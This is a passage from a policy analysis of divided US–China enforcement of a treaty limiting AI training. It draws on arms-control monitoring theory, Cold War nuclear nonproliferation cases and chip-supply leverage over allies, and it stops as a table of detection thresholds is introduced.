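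Under joint enforcement, a disagreement over what to permit surfaces quickly because both governments have to approve each action, though it may also keep them from acting. Under divided enforcement, each government acts on its own judgment, so the disagreement can go unnoticed until one of them permits something that horrifies the other. The two governments therefore need shared judgment about as much under divided enforcement as under joint enforcement. A fixed limit on computation reduces that need under either arrangement, at least until the limit has to be lowered.

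#### Diligence

Divided enforcement greatly increases the need to trust the other side's diligence. Officials in Washington would depend on officials in Beijing to search for hidden projects, follow up tips and close what they find, for as long as the agreement lasts. A search is harder to judge than the closure of a known site, because investigators may report nothing simply because they didn't look. And if a covered project survives in China's sphere, Americans may not be able to tell whether Chinese officials missed it, lacked the power to stop it or chose to leave it alone.

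The Dubai raids reveal little about diligence because none of the three governments had an obvious reason to protect the fraudsters. The suspects were mainly from Southeast Asia, and Americans had lost millions of dollars, according to dpa-AFX's *276 Arrested In Crackdown On Cryptocurrency Scam Centers* (2026). The published figures still differ. China's ministry counted 276 arrests, whereas the FBI, as reported by Global Times, gave 300, along with $300 million in assets and thousands of freed workers. The difference may only reflect rounding or later arrests. A similar discrepancy in a report on closed AI projects would be more worrying, and harder to resolve for a government whose agents had not taken part.

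### The trade-off between transparency and security

Under divided enforcement, the rule that keeps a rival's agents away from a power's secrets also keeps them from seeing how well that power polices its bloc. Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of conflict between secrecy and monitoring is the main reason arms control is so rare.

In one model of arms control, there are two rival states, one of which might secretly arm. Arming and fighting are expensive, so both states would gain from a deal that prevented them. For the deal to last, monitoring has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring makes cheating unprofitable. The security requirement is that it doesn't reveal so much that the watching state would do better to use what it has learned to attack, or to arm itself, than to keep the deal.

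The transparency requirement can be written as an inequality. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, k the cost of the attempt and W the gain from success. Let τ be the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S the surplus from the deal, which the cheater loses if the rival finds out. A successful attempt becomes known anyway. Leaving aside a discount for delay, the arming state complies if

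[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k.

The left side is the expected penalty for cheating and the right side is the expected profit. With invented values of 10 for S, 40 for W and 1 for k, the rival has to detect about 22 percent of unfinished attempts if an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and about 63 percent if the chance is 20 percent. This is a problem for AI agreements, because a prohibited training run may take only weeks.

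If the watching state can learn enough from its own spies and satellites, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which requires no access. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the arming state admits inspectors or supplies information. If the access needed to reassure one side would endanger the other, they make no deal. But if access reveals nothing of military value, a deal is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China could.

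The historical cases fit this pattern fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They didn't limit military aircraft, because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how little it had in stock, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed letting inspectors visit almost any missile-related site at any time, and the talks failed. Later they proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. The United States and the Soviet Union then signed the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

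#### Whether division escapes the trade-off

Divided enforcement would escape the trade-off if it could work as a closed deal, with each power judging the other's policing from a distance. That depends on whether covered projects are more like battleships or aircraft factories. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be more like a battleship, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites could find, and governments could keep their military AI systems in other buildings, where inspectors wouldn't see them. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computation.

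Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less confident. They think secret data centers may be hard to detect and that a government under a ban would probably spread its training across several small ones, so they would rather track the chips. They also say most technical methods for checking how chips are used need years of research, but physical access can often substitute until then. At a limit as low as MIRI's, a covered project is more like an aircraft factory. A closed deal might therefore work for a ban on new giant data centers, but probably not for a low limit on training in existing ones.

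Where a closed deal isn't possible, divided enforcement moves the trade-off from the data centers to the regulators. To judge how well Chinese officials police AI, Americans would want to know which tips the officials received, where they searched and which cases they dropped. Records of this could reveal informants, surveillance methods and the weak points of Chinese companies. Iraq had a similar difficulty with its Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programs and protected Saddam, so inspectors couldn't investigate the hiding without learning about his protection. In the United States, the officials who track chips for an AI agreement might also enforce export controls against China, and they would be reluctant to show Beijing how they work.

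The two powers might also differ in how much access they want. Coe and Vaynman found that American leaders in the Cold War saw their society's openness as a disadvantage, because Moscow could learn a lot about the United States without inspections. Washington therefore favored cooperative monitoring, which Moscow resisted. By that logic, Beijing should be more comfortable than Washington with divided enforcement, since it could learn about lax American enforcement from the press. In the AI Futures Project's shorter scenarios, however, China insists on verification and the United States refuses. This could happen if American data centers held more valuable secrets, as they probably would while the United States was ahead.

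### The argument for dividing enforcement

No government has made a detailed case for divided enforcement, but the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China don't trust each other enough to share intelligence and act together against AI projects.
2. If each polices only its own sphere, neither has to trust the other with its secrets or depend on it during an operation.
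3. Each has its own reasons to police its sphere diligently, because dangerous AI threatens it too.
4. The two spheres contain nearly all the projects that matter.

Therefore, the two powers could agree on divided enforcement more easily than on joint enforcement, and would still stop most covered projects.

The claim about present distrust may be true but irrelevant, because Washington and Beijing haven't yet agreed on any list of prohibited projects. By the time they did, something would have changed, perhaps because an accident had frightened them both, and their willingness to work together might have changed too. Their police already cooperate more than many people would have guessed. According to Global Times, FBI Director Kash Patel says that agents have traveled to China to work on cases and that Chinese officers have visited the United States. But AI secrets are much more valuable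 than those in a fraud case, and a shared fright wouldn't change that. The two powers might therefore share some intelligence, but probably not enough to run a worldwide campaign together.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is the main problem for the claim that dividing enforcement spares each power from exposing its secrets. Each power can enforce the rules in its own bloc without exposing them, but it may have to expose them to convince the other that it has done so. A government that wanted as much certainty as joint enforcement would provide might have to ask for nearly as much access. Dividing the work reduces the trust needed only to the extent that each power settles for less certainty or can check the other's enforcement from a distance.

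The claim that self-interest will make each power diligent seems the weakest of the four. Katzke and Futerman defend something close to it. They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race if the other holds back too. In their view, even the winner of a race would face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy, so a state has no reason to cheat on a partner that is complying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) instead models the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather race even if the other holds back. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Without monitoring, it therefore does better by advancing, whatever its rival does.

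The two models differ mainly over how dangerous it is to cheat successfully. Gan assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if one country advances alone, compared with 10 percent if both pause. If the other numbers stay the same, advancing secretly stops being worthwhile once the first risk exceeds 34 percent. Self-interest would therefore lead a government to police itself only if it thought a secret project was very dangerous. Otherwise it would be tempted to look away, and the other government would find it hard to check which view it held. Gan notes that no evidence guides the values the model gives to survival and strategic control.

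The claim that the two spheres contain nearly everything that matters is more plausible today than it will be later. Enforcement would push projects toward places the two powers had failed to cover, including countries that belong to neither bloc and allies that resist pressure. Joint enforcement would have gaps too, but if the two powers found a project in one, neither would have to wait for the other to decide who was responsible for it.

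These objections weaken the claim that divided enforcement would stop most covered projects more than the claim that the two powers could agree on it more easily. A government might sign because the agreement left so much to its discretion.

### A threshold for cooperation

A simple model shows how these considerations can pull against each other. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, a government gains G if its partner behaves well and loses L if it doesn't. If p is the probability of good behavior, the expected result of cooperating is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p is greater than

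p* = L / (G + L).

| Arrangement | Gain G | Loss L | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint enforcement | 10 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Divided enforcement | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Divided, with unseen light policing | 7 | 14 | 0.67 |
| Divided, with unseen light policing and gaps | 3 | 14 | 0.82 |

Joint enforcement offers the largest gain, because it could reach projects almost anywhere, but also risks the largest loss, because a bad partner could steal secrets or abandon an operation midway. Divided enforcement reaches fewer projects but puts less at risk, so a government would need only a 50% chance that its partner will act in good faith.

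The loss of 7 assumes that a government soon notices when the other power polices lightly and can then respond. If it doesn't notice, it goes on restraining its own companies while its rival's companies pull ahead. Doubling the loss to 14 raises the threshold to 0.67, still below the figure for joint enforcement. But if projects also escape through gaps between the blocs, the agreement is worth less even when the partner is honest. With the loss at 14, divided enforcement has the higher threshold once the gain falls below about 4.7, and at a gain of 3 its threshold is 0.82.

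Only the ratio of loss to gain affects the threshold, so people who disagree about the stakes can reach very different answers. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. Two of the other payoffs seem to be printed in the wrong order, since as printed, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that races. With those two swapped, a government that holds back gains 8 if its rival does the same and loses 1 if it doesn't. The threshold is then only a one-in-nine chance that the rival holds back, so a government that accepted these figures would need very little trust in its rival.

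A lower threshold doesn't by itself make a deal more likely, because p refers to different acts in the two designs. Under joint enforcement, p is mainly the probability that the partner protects shared secrets and completes operations. Under divided enforcement, it is the probability that the partner properly polices its own companies and allies, year after year, without the other side present. An American official might put the chance of good behavior at 0.80 in joint operations, where American colleagues would be present, and at 0.45 for unsupervised policing. Using the first two rows of the table, joint enforcement would be worth 2 and divided enforcement −0.7, so the official should prefer joint enforcement even though its threshold is higher.

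Passing a threshold by a wide margin also doesn't show which design is better. If p were 0.90 under both designs, joint enforcement would be worth 6 and divided enforcement 5.6. Division is most attractive to governments that are unsure of each other and loses its advantage when they are confident.

The model also leaves out a government's own temptation to cheat. In Gan's game, each country would want to advance secretly even if it were certain the other would pause. Confidence in a partner doesn't remove that temptation, so each side also needs a reason to fear being caught. Gan calculates that a 32 percent chance of detection in time would be enough to deter cheating, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Gan considers only the resources that monitoring requires and leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman emphasize.

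Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives a historical reason to doubt that uncertain rivals would accept loose monitoring. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that adversaries are more likely to reach one when political change in a rival country makes them less sure of its intentions. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival has strong incentives to cheat won't sign, while one that is 50 percent sure may take the risk, but only with extensive monitoring. The threshold of 0.50 seems to favor governments in the second group, and if Vaynman is right, they would demand the kind of access that divided enforcement is supposed to make unnecessary.

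## Whether a leading power can restrain its own allies

American officials could police their bloc honestly and energetically and still fail because an ally wouldn't cooperate. If a Japanese company began a prohibited training run and the Japanese government refused to stop it, the United States would have to change that government's mind or admit to China that it couldn't. The nearest precedent is the Cold War effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, when the United States and the Soviet Union each pressured their own allies. Most of those allies ended up without the bomb, but some needed watching for many years. The superpowers failed with allies that could do without their support or that they needed too much to offend.

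### How the superpowers came to restrain their own sides

Both superpowers began by helping their allies. In the 1950s they gave up secrecy and shared nuclear technology with countries such as France and China, according to *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller (Watson Institute, 2019). Soon afterwards they worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, which applies safeguards to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 1968 they opened for signature the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required every other member to do without.

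Some scholars see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced a discriminatory rule on everybody else. Others see a grand bargain, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines the two views. In its game-theoretic model, most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. The superpowers coerce the few that still want the bomb, which is feasible only because the others need no coercion. Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the treaty. They conclude that the system substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

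Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation on nonproliferation collusion because the two reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of particular states. Each also needed the other to hold back. If Moscow had offered protection or technology to an ally that Washington was threatening, Washington might have lost the ally without stopping its nuclear program. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), a collection of reviews in *Article Review Forum 68*, quotes Coe and Vaynman's finding that the superpowers avoided giving such states "assistance, reassurance, or any support". Divided enforcement would need a similar promise. While Washington withheld chips from an ally with a covered project, Beijing would have to turn down that ally's orders, however tempting the sale.

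Scholars disagree about why the superpowers changed their minds. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned from France and China, which became much more troublesome allies as they acquired the bomb. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing arsenal, which left both superpowers vulnerable, and to Soviet fear of a West German bomb. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a leading power has a selfish reason to restrain its allies' AI projects, since an ally with its own superintelligence would no longer need to listen to it. If Nuti is right, each power may care mainly about a few countries it fears. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said in the late 1960s that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. Moscow didn't criticize India's 1974 nuclear test.

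The superpowers sometimes exchanged warnings too. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellite images confirmed the preparations, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test didn't take place. A notice under divided enforcement would work similarly. But South Africa went on to build six bombs in secret before dismantling them around 1990, so the pressure stopped only the part of the program that satellites could see.

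Petrovics (2026) argues in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the cooperation that held this system together. Julia Macdonald asked in the 2017 forum whether China would be as willing as the Soviet Union had been to collude with Washington, and nobody knows yet whether it would be on AI.

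### American pressure on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan

In the 1960s West Germany had perhaps the strongest protection any American ally has ever had. It had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons on its soil that its own soldiers could physically access. Its leaders still wanted the option of having their own bomb. This was not unusual, since 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to a count that Miller (2016) repeats in *Article Review 50*.

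Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that an ally in a dangerous region can never be sure its protection will last, so it wants a bomb as insurance. More reassurance doesn't solve the problem. The stronger state has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally continues, and promise to keep protecting it if the ally stops. The threat works if the ally depends heavily on the stronger state's army. In Gerzhoy's account, this combination ended West Germany's nuclear weapons effort, which had begun in 1954. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969.

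Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, doubts that such threats work, because an ally that wants the bomb for fear of abandonment should want it more when threatened with abandonment. He argues that economic and technological dependence gives a patron its best leverage, and that Washington had severe difficulty with West Germany and Japan, both of which kept the ability to enrich uranium and recover plutonium. The two accounts may be closer than they look. A threat paired with a believable promise gives the ally a way to keep its protection, whereas an unexplained troop withdrawal only gives it a reason to arm. Miller notes that Bonn's interest in the bomb revived after President Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for NATO allies to share control of nuclear weapons.

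South Korea fits both accounts. Between 1974 and 1976, Washington pushed it into ratifying the NPT, threatened its financing for nuclear power stations, and hinted that the alliance was at risk. Seoul cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Jimmy Carter then became president after campaigning to withdraw American ground troops from the country. Lanoszka relates that in mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend its nuclear umbrella to South Korea, as it had to Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea was already under it. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korean violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s. Lanoszka warns against generalizing from this case, because the state of the South Korean program made it an easy target.

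#### Fifteen years of watching Taiwan

The American records on Taiwan are unusually detailed. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) starts with a 1972 intelligence estimate, written when President Nixon was courting Beijing and Taiwan had reason to wonder how long American support would last. The CIA thought that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a bomb, but doubted that it would actually build one. A research reactor Taiwan had bought from Canada could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

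Taiwan needed a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan was discussing one with Belgian and French companies. They sent a team of experts, who warned that American nuclear cooperation was at risk, and Taiwan's foreign minister assured them that the idea had been dropped. By 1976 American officials had what they considered conclusive evidence of a secret effort to acquire the technology. The American ambassador protested, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop.

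In January 1977, four months later, American and international inspectors found more suspicious activity. Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond through which fuel rods could be removed, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2007). Washington demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor and redirect its research toward power generation, and in April Chiang gave in to a note demanding changes. In 1978 American inspectors saw signs of a secret uranium enrichment program. Washington protested again, and Taiwan made another promise. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, Washington also insisted that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities, and it monitored Taiwanese scientists by working with them on permitted projects.

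Taiwan tried again in the 1980s. By then the CIA had recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear research institute. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, vanished with his family while on vacation. American officials soon visited and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan hadn't yet separated any plutonium in it. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the cell and shut down the reactor. A brief report in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) identified Chang as a top-level informant and said Taiwan had repeatedly denied any plans for nuclear weapons.

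It took Washington over 15 years to end Taiwan's nuclear weapons program, even though Taiwan depended on the United States for survival and let American inspectors in. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Burr points out that an authoritarian government could give way without worrying about public opinion. Taiwan and South Korea are now democracies, where an opposition party could use a secret American demand to close a national AI project against the government.

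Washington also worried that a Taiwanese bomb would endanger its efforts to establish normal relations with China. This is perhaps the closest Cold War precedent for dividing enforcement between the United States and China, because American officials restrained an ally partly out of concern for how Beijing would react. But they did it quietly because, according to Lanoszka, they wanted to avoid alarming China and Japan.

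Secrecy can also make it easier for the ally to comply. Reid Pauly's research, described in the Watson Institute's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021), suggests that governments caught working on a bomb are more likely to stop if they can deny having broken the rules. Under divided enforcement, Washington would have to tell Beijing what it had found, which would make it harder for the ally to save face. A confidential report might mostly avoid this problem if Chinese officials kept the secret.

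### Soviet control of fuel, and the exception of China

Moscow relied less on finding out whether its allies were seeking a bomb, because it controlled their reactor fuel. It built power reactors in countries such as East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria, supplied their fuel, and generally took the used fuel, with the plutonium in it, back to the Soviet Union. To build a bomb, Hungary would have had to hold back fuel that Soviet officials expected to receive, and then build a reprocessing plant without their help.

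Of the seven Warsaw Pact members that Lanoszka counts, only Romania ever considered getting nuclear weapons, compared with five of fourteen NATO allies by the 1970s. The fuel system was not the only reason. Soviet troops were stationed in several of these countries and had crushed a Hungarian uprising in 1956 and a reforming Czechoslovak government in 1968. Romania, which had no Soviet troops after 1958, was also the least obedient member in other matters. An American president can't coerce NATO allies this way, and a Chinese leader would find it hard to do so with Pakistan or Russia.

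In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and technical data, but it withdrew the offer in 1959 and recalled its advisers in 1960. By then Soviet specialists had helped design the main plants for producing bomb material and had trained many Chinese scientists. The break slowed the program, but China tested a bomb in October 1964. Cutting off fuel would have worked better than cutting off advice, because China would have needed more fuel to keep a reactor running but could go on using what its engineers had already learned.

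### France, Israel and Pakistan

France had its own uranium and reactors, and its government doubted that the United States would risk New York to save Paris. France tested a bomb in 1960. In the mid-1960s Washington refused to let it buy some powerful American computers for its weapons laboratories, an early attempt to restrain an ally by denying it computing power. The refusal delayed France slightly, if at all, and it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The refusal also gave France a reason to stop buying American computers, and encouraged its government to launch Plan Calcul, a program to build a national computer industry.

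French companies were suppliers too, building Israel's reactor at Dimona and offering reprocessing technology to South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan. Washington therefore had to restrain the allies that sold nuclear equipment as well as those that wanted to buy it. American experts visited Dimona several times in the 1960s, but Israel hid the underground plant where it extracted plutonium. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test a bomb nor announce that it had one, and Washington stopped pressing it to join the NPT.

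Pakistan is the clearest case of a patron putting another goal ahead of restraining its ally. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of the Pakistani nuclear program. At the end of that year Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, explained that the United States still objected to the program but "we will now set that aside for the time being". From 1985 the Pressler Amendment allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this as evidence against it accumulated. In 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush refused and the aid stopped, but Pakistan went on to test nuclear weapons in 1998.

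Scholars disagree about what to call these outcomes. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work the forum reviews, think the secret deals continued nonproliferation policy, because an undeclared bomb is less likely to provoke the neighbors into building their own. Nuti thinks Washington was making the best of a defeat it had accepted for Cold War reasons. Both views may be right about the nuclear cases, but only the first would reassure a government that had signed an AI agreement. If Washington let an ally keep a prohibited model as long as it stayed secret, the model would still exist and Beijing would have been deceived.

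### The conditions for success, applied to AI

Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the allies that Washington coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programs. Sweden was officially neutral, so a formal alliance isn't essential. In the cases described above, success depended on the ally's need for protection, a supply that the patron controlled, early detection, and a patron that cared more about stopping the bomb than about keeping the ally's goodwill.

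Taiwan, South Korea and Japan still rely on the United States for protection against much stronger or nuclear-armed neighbors, as most of Europe does against Russia. Washington could in theory use Gerzhoy's combination of threat and promise, but allies might doubt that it would abandon Japan over a data center. The threat might be believable if American leaders thought the project could produce superintelligence within months, but much less so for a training run just over MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The lower the limit, the more often Washington would have to rely on smaller penalties.

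The ally would also be accepting an agreement that its protector had made with the country it feared. West Germany did this in the 1960s, when Washington negotiated the NPT with Moscow, but Washington had to keep its troops there.

AI chips seem to be the obvious equivalent of reactor fuel, as a supply that a leading power could cut off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. However, a power station needs new fuel every year or two, whereas a data center can keep using its chips until they fail or become obsolete. The supplier also has no equivalent of used fuel to take back. *The Closing Window* points out that a government that expects a ban can stockpile chips before it starts.

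Rented computing is closer to the Soviet fuel system. An American cloud provider can cut off a French or Japanese customer within minutes, and the customer keeps no chips. Washington would therefore have more control over allies that rent from American companies than over allies that own their data centers. It would probably also have more control over allies that buy a few chips each year than over those that have just bought a large number. This is one reason several allied governments want their own data centers.

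**Early detection.** Taiwan's hot cell had not yet produced plutonium when American officials found it, so dismantling it was enough. Lanoszka's main conclusion is that it's easier to keep an ally from becoming interested in nuclear weapons than to change its mind afterwards. This is probably even truer of AI. A patron can ship plutonium abroad and count it, but the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a cheap portable drive, and *The Closing Window* doubts that any government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it may take only a few.

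AI projects also move faster than nuclear ones. Washington had time to protest to Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978, despite being lied to in between, but a prohibited training run might be over in weeks. A leading power that waited for proof before approaching an ally would usually be too late, so it would do better to follow Moscow's example and control the supply of chips before anyone misuses them. That might mean approving each large chip purchase and keeping the right to inspect the buyer.

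The United States wants many things from its allies besides restraint in AI, including military bases, arms purchases and help keeping advanced technology from China. The accord it announced with nine partners in November 2026 depends on their goodwill. If an ally became as important in a crisis over Taiwan as Pakistan was in Afghanistan, American officials might well overlook its AI project for a time.

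### American and Chinese leverage compared

The table roughly compares the two powers' leverage. It lists the European Union as well as the Netherlands, which is a member, because EU members share a market and many of their technology laws.

| Partner | Need for the leading power's protection | What the leading power could cut off | What the partner could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
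| Taiwan | Very high, but no defense treaty | Weapons, chip designs and orders | Most of the leading AI chips |
| Japan | High, with a treaty and American bases | AI chips and cloud services | Chipmaking materials and equipment |
| South Korea | High, with a treaty and American troops | AI chips and cloud services | Advanced memory chips |
| Netherlands | Moderate, through NATO | Parts for chipmaking machines | The machines that make leading chips |
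| Britain | Moderate to high | AI chips, intelligence and nuclear support | Intelligence and military bases |
| European Union | Moderate, mostly through NATO | AI chips and cloud services | Access to a large market |
| **China** | | | |
| North Korea | High, with a treaty | Oil, food and most of its trade | Stability on China's border |
| Pakistan | Moderate, without a treaty | Weapons and loans | Cooperation against India |
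| Russia | Low, with its own nuclear arsenal | Electronics and trade | Energy and diplomatic support |

Washington has already persuaded some of these allies to restrict the chip trade. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China. The United States imposed much broader controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed after months of negotiation. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September, though they didn't match the American ones exactly. Persuading these allies to close a domestic AI project would be harder than persuading them to limit sales to China, a country they had their own reasons to worry about.

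Britain would probably be easier to persuade than France. Both have nuclear weapons, but Lanoszka notes that only France can maintain its own without American technological support. France also has an ambitious AI developer, Mistral, and can bring the rest of the European Union into a dispute. The EU already has its own AI law and nuclear materials inspectors, so its members might accept limits more readily from Brussels than from Washington, but American officials would then depend on a regulator they couldn't instruct.

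China's only formal defense treaty is with North Korea, which it has struggled to restrain. North Korea depends on China for most of its trade and much of its oil, yet it carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Beijing condemned the tests and voted for United Nations sanctions, but it was unwilling to cut off enough trade to threaten the regime, so North Korea's dependence gave it limited influence. Beijing seems to have feared a collapse on its border, and American troops moving north, more than a North Korean bomb. China might have the same difficulty stopping an AI project there, although North Korea would struggle to obtain the chips.

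If Lanoszka is right that economic dependence is the better lever, China's lack of treaty allies may matter less than it seems. Beijing can offer loans, construction contracts and access to a huge market. But it can't yet threaten to withhold many leading AI chips, since its own developers want all they can get. Russia would be the most awkward case. It has bought much of its electronics from China since Western countries imposed sanctions over the war in Ukraine, which gives Beijing some influence. But if Moscow started a secret military AI project, Chinese officials would have little hope of inspecting it and might not want to try, so a promise that made China responsible for enforcement in Russia would probably achieve very little.

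China has fewer rich partners to restrain, so it may be able to promise less and keep most of that promise. Many countries in the American bloc have the money and skills to build advanced AI. Washington would have more leverage than Beijing but also a much larger job, and Beijing could reasonably worry about how many of those countries would comply. Countries in neither bloc are a separate problem.

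### Allies that hold the supply

In the nuclear cases, the patron usually controlled something the ally needed and depended little on the ally for anything similar. Taiwan, for example, had no way to shut down American reactors. Today Taiwan could nearly cut off the supply of new American AI chips, so it would make little sense for the United States to threaten to withhold chips from it. South Korean memory chips and Dutch chipmaking machines are almost as hard to replace.

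*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the controlled nuclear goods it considers, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. When Washington objected to a nuclear sale in the 1970s, the buyer could try another supplier, as Taiwan did in Belgium, France and the Netherlands. A country that lost access to leading AI chips would have almost nowhere else to buy them. This makes a joint embargo very powerful, but it also gives each supplier something close to a veto. If the Netherlands refused to take part, or was itself the target, American pressure would be much weaker.

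The United States and its chip-supplying allies depend on each other. TSMC relies on American customers and design software, and ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in California. Either side could hurt the other badly, so both would have a strong reason to negotiate. Washington would probably have to offer guaranteed access to chips, or a say in setting the limits, in return for compliance. This resembles the grand bargain in Coe and Vaynman's theory more than the cartel. If they are right that the superpowers would have the means to coerce only a few states, it would make sense for Washington to win the main chip suppliers' consent through such offers, which might leave it free to pressure one or two other states.

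A cap on training would be expensive even for governments willing to enforce it, because it would reduce demand for new chips. Some of the companies that lost sales would be the most valuable in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Those governments would be enforcing the cap while the United States and China decided how strict it should be. But if American developers needed fewer chips, a supplier's threat to stop shipments would put less pressure on Washington.

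For now, the allies with the most control over the supply chain mostly lack large AI projects to protect. South Korea has little compute, and the leading European developers are in France rather than the Netherlands. An ally with both would be much harder to restrain. Japan is perhaps the closest to having both. It is wealthy, makes chipmaking equipment, and backs a company, Rapidus, that is trying to manufacture leading-edge chips in Japan.

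## Why a power might police its own side lightly

If an American company broke a limit that Washington had promised to enforce, American officials could close the project without an ally's help. They might still let it continue because the model was valuable or its developer had friends in government, and tell Beijing that they had found nothing. *Light policing* means deliberately enforcing the agreed limits less strictly on one's own side than promised. An agency can usually do this without an outright lie, by leaving inspectors' jobs unfilled, warning a company before a visit, or imposing a fine too small to matter to the company.

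The United States policed an ally lightly when it tolerated Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. A government is probably even more tempted to go easy on a domestic developer, whose success brings it tax revenue, jobs and perhaps a military advantage.

### Light policing, incapacity and honest disagreement

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that a covered project in Texas is still running six months after Beijing complained about it. American officials may have decided to spare it. They may instead have tried to close it and lost in court, or examined the model and sincerely concluded that it was safe. The data center looks the same from Beijing in each case, but the right response differs. Sanctions make sense against a government that is cheating, but are mostly ineffective against one that needs better laws or more inspectors. If the disagreement is sincere, the two governments have reason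 to renegotiate the list of covered projects.

Beijing could probably learn the most about whether American officials were unable or unwilling to enforce the rules by comparing cases. If they closed a small foreign-owned project within a week but spent a year investigating a national champion for the same offense, they would have shown that they could act. Beijing could also send them tips. Officials who can't find a project should welcome a tip about it, so if they didn't act on several good ones, incapacity would be harder to believe.

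Officials who sincerely think a training method is safe should have said so before a domestic company depended on it. They should also accept the method when a Chinese company uses it.

These tests work badly when a government has chosen to keep its own enforcement powers weak. A president who has never asked Congress for the power to close a data center may truthfully say that he lacks it. The explanation can also differ between officials, as when ministers want a project closed but a provincial governor protects it.

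### A simple model of the temptation

A government that tolerates a covered project keeps most of the benefit on its own side, while an accident or an attack could hurt people anywhere. Let b be the benefit to its own side and h the part of the expected harm that falls there. Let q be the chance that the other power detects the light policing, and S the penalty if it does. Light policing pays when

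b > h + qS.

With invented values of 5 for b, 2 for h and 6 for S, the government is deterred only if q exceeds 0.5. The inequality leaves out the harm to everyone else. If the project also does an expected 8 units of harm abroad, the world loses a net 5 by letting it continue, but a government that tolerates it without being caught gains 3.

The table shows how high the chance of detection must be to deter light policing when the benefit is 5.

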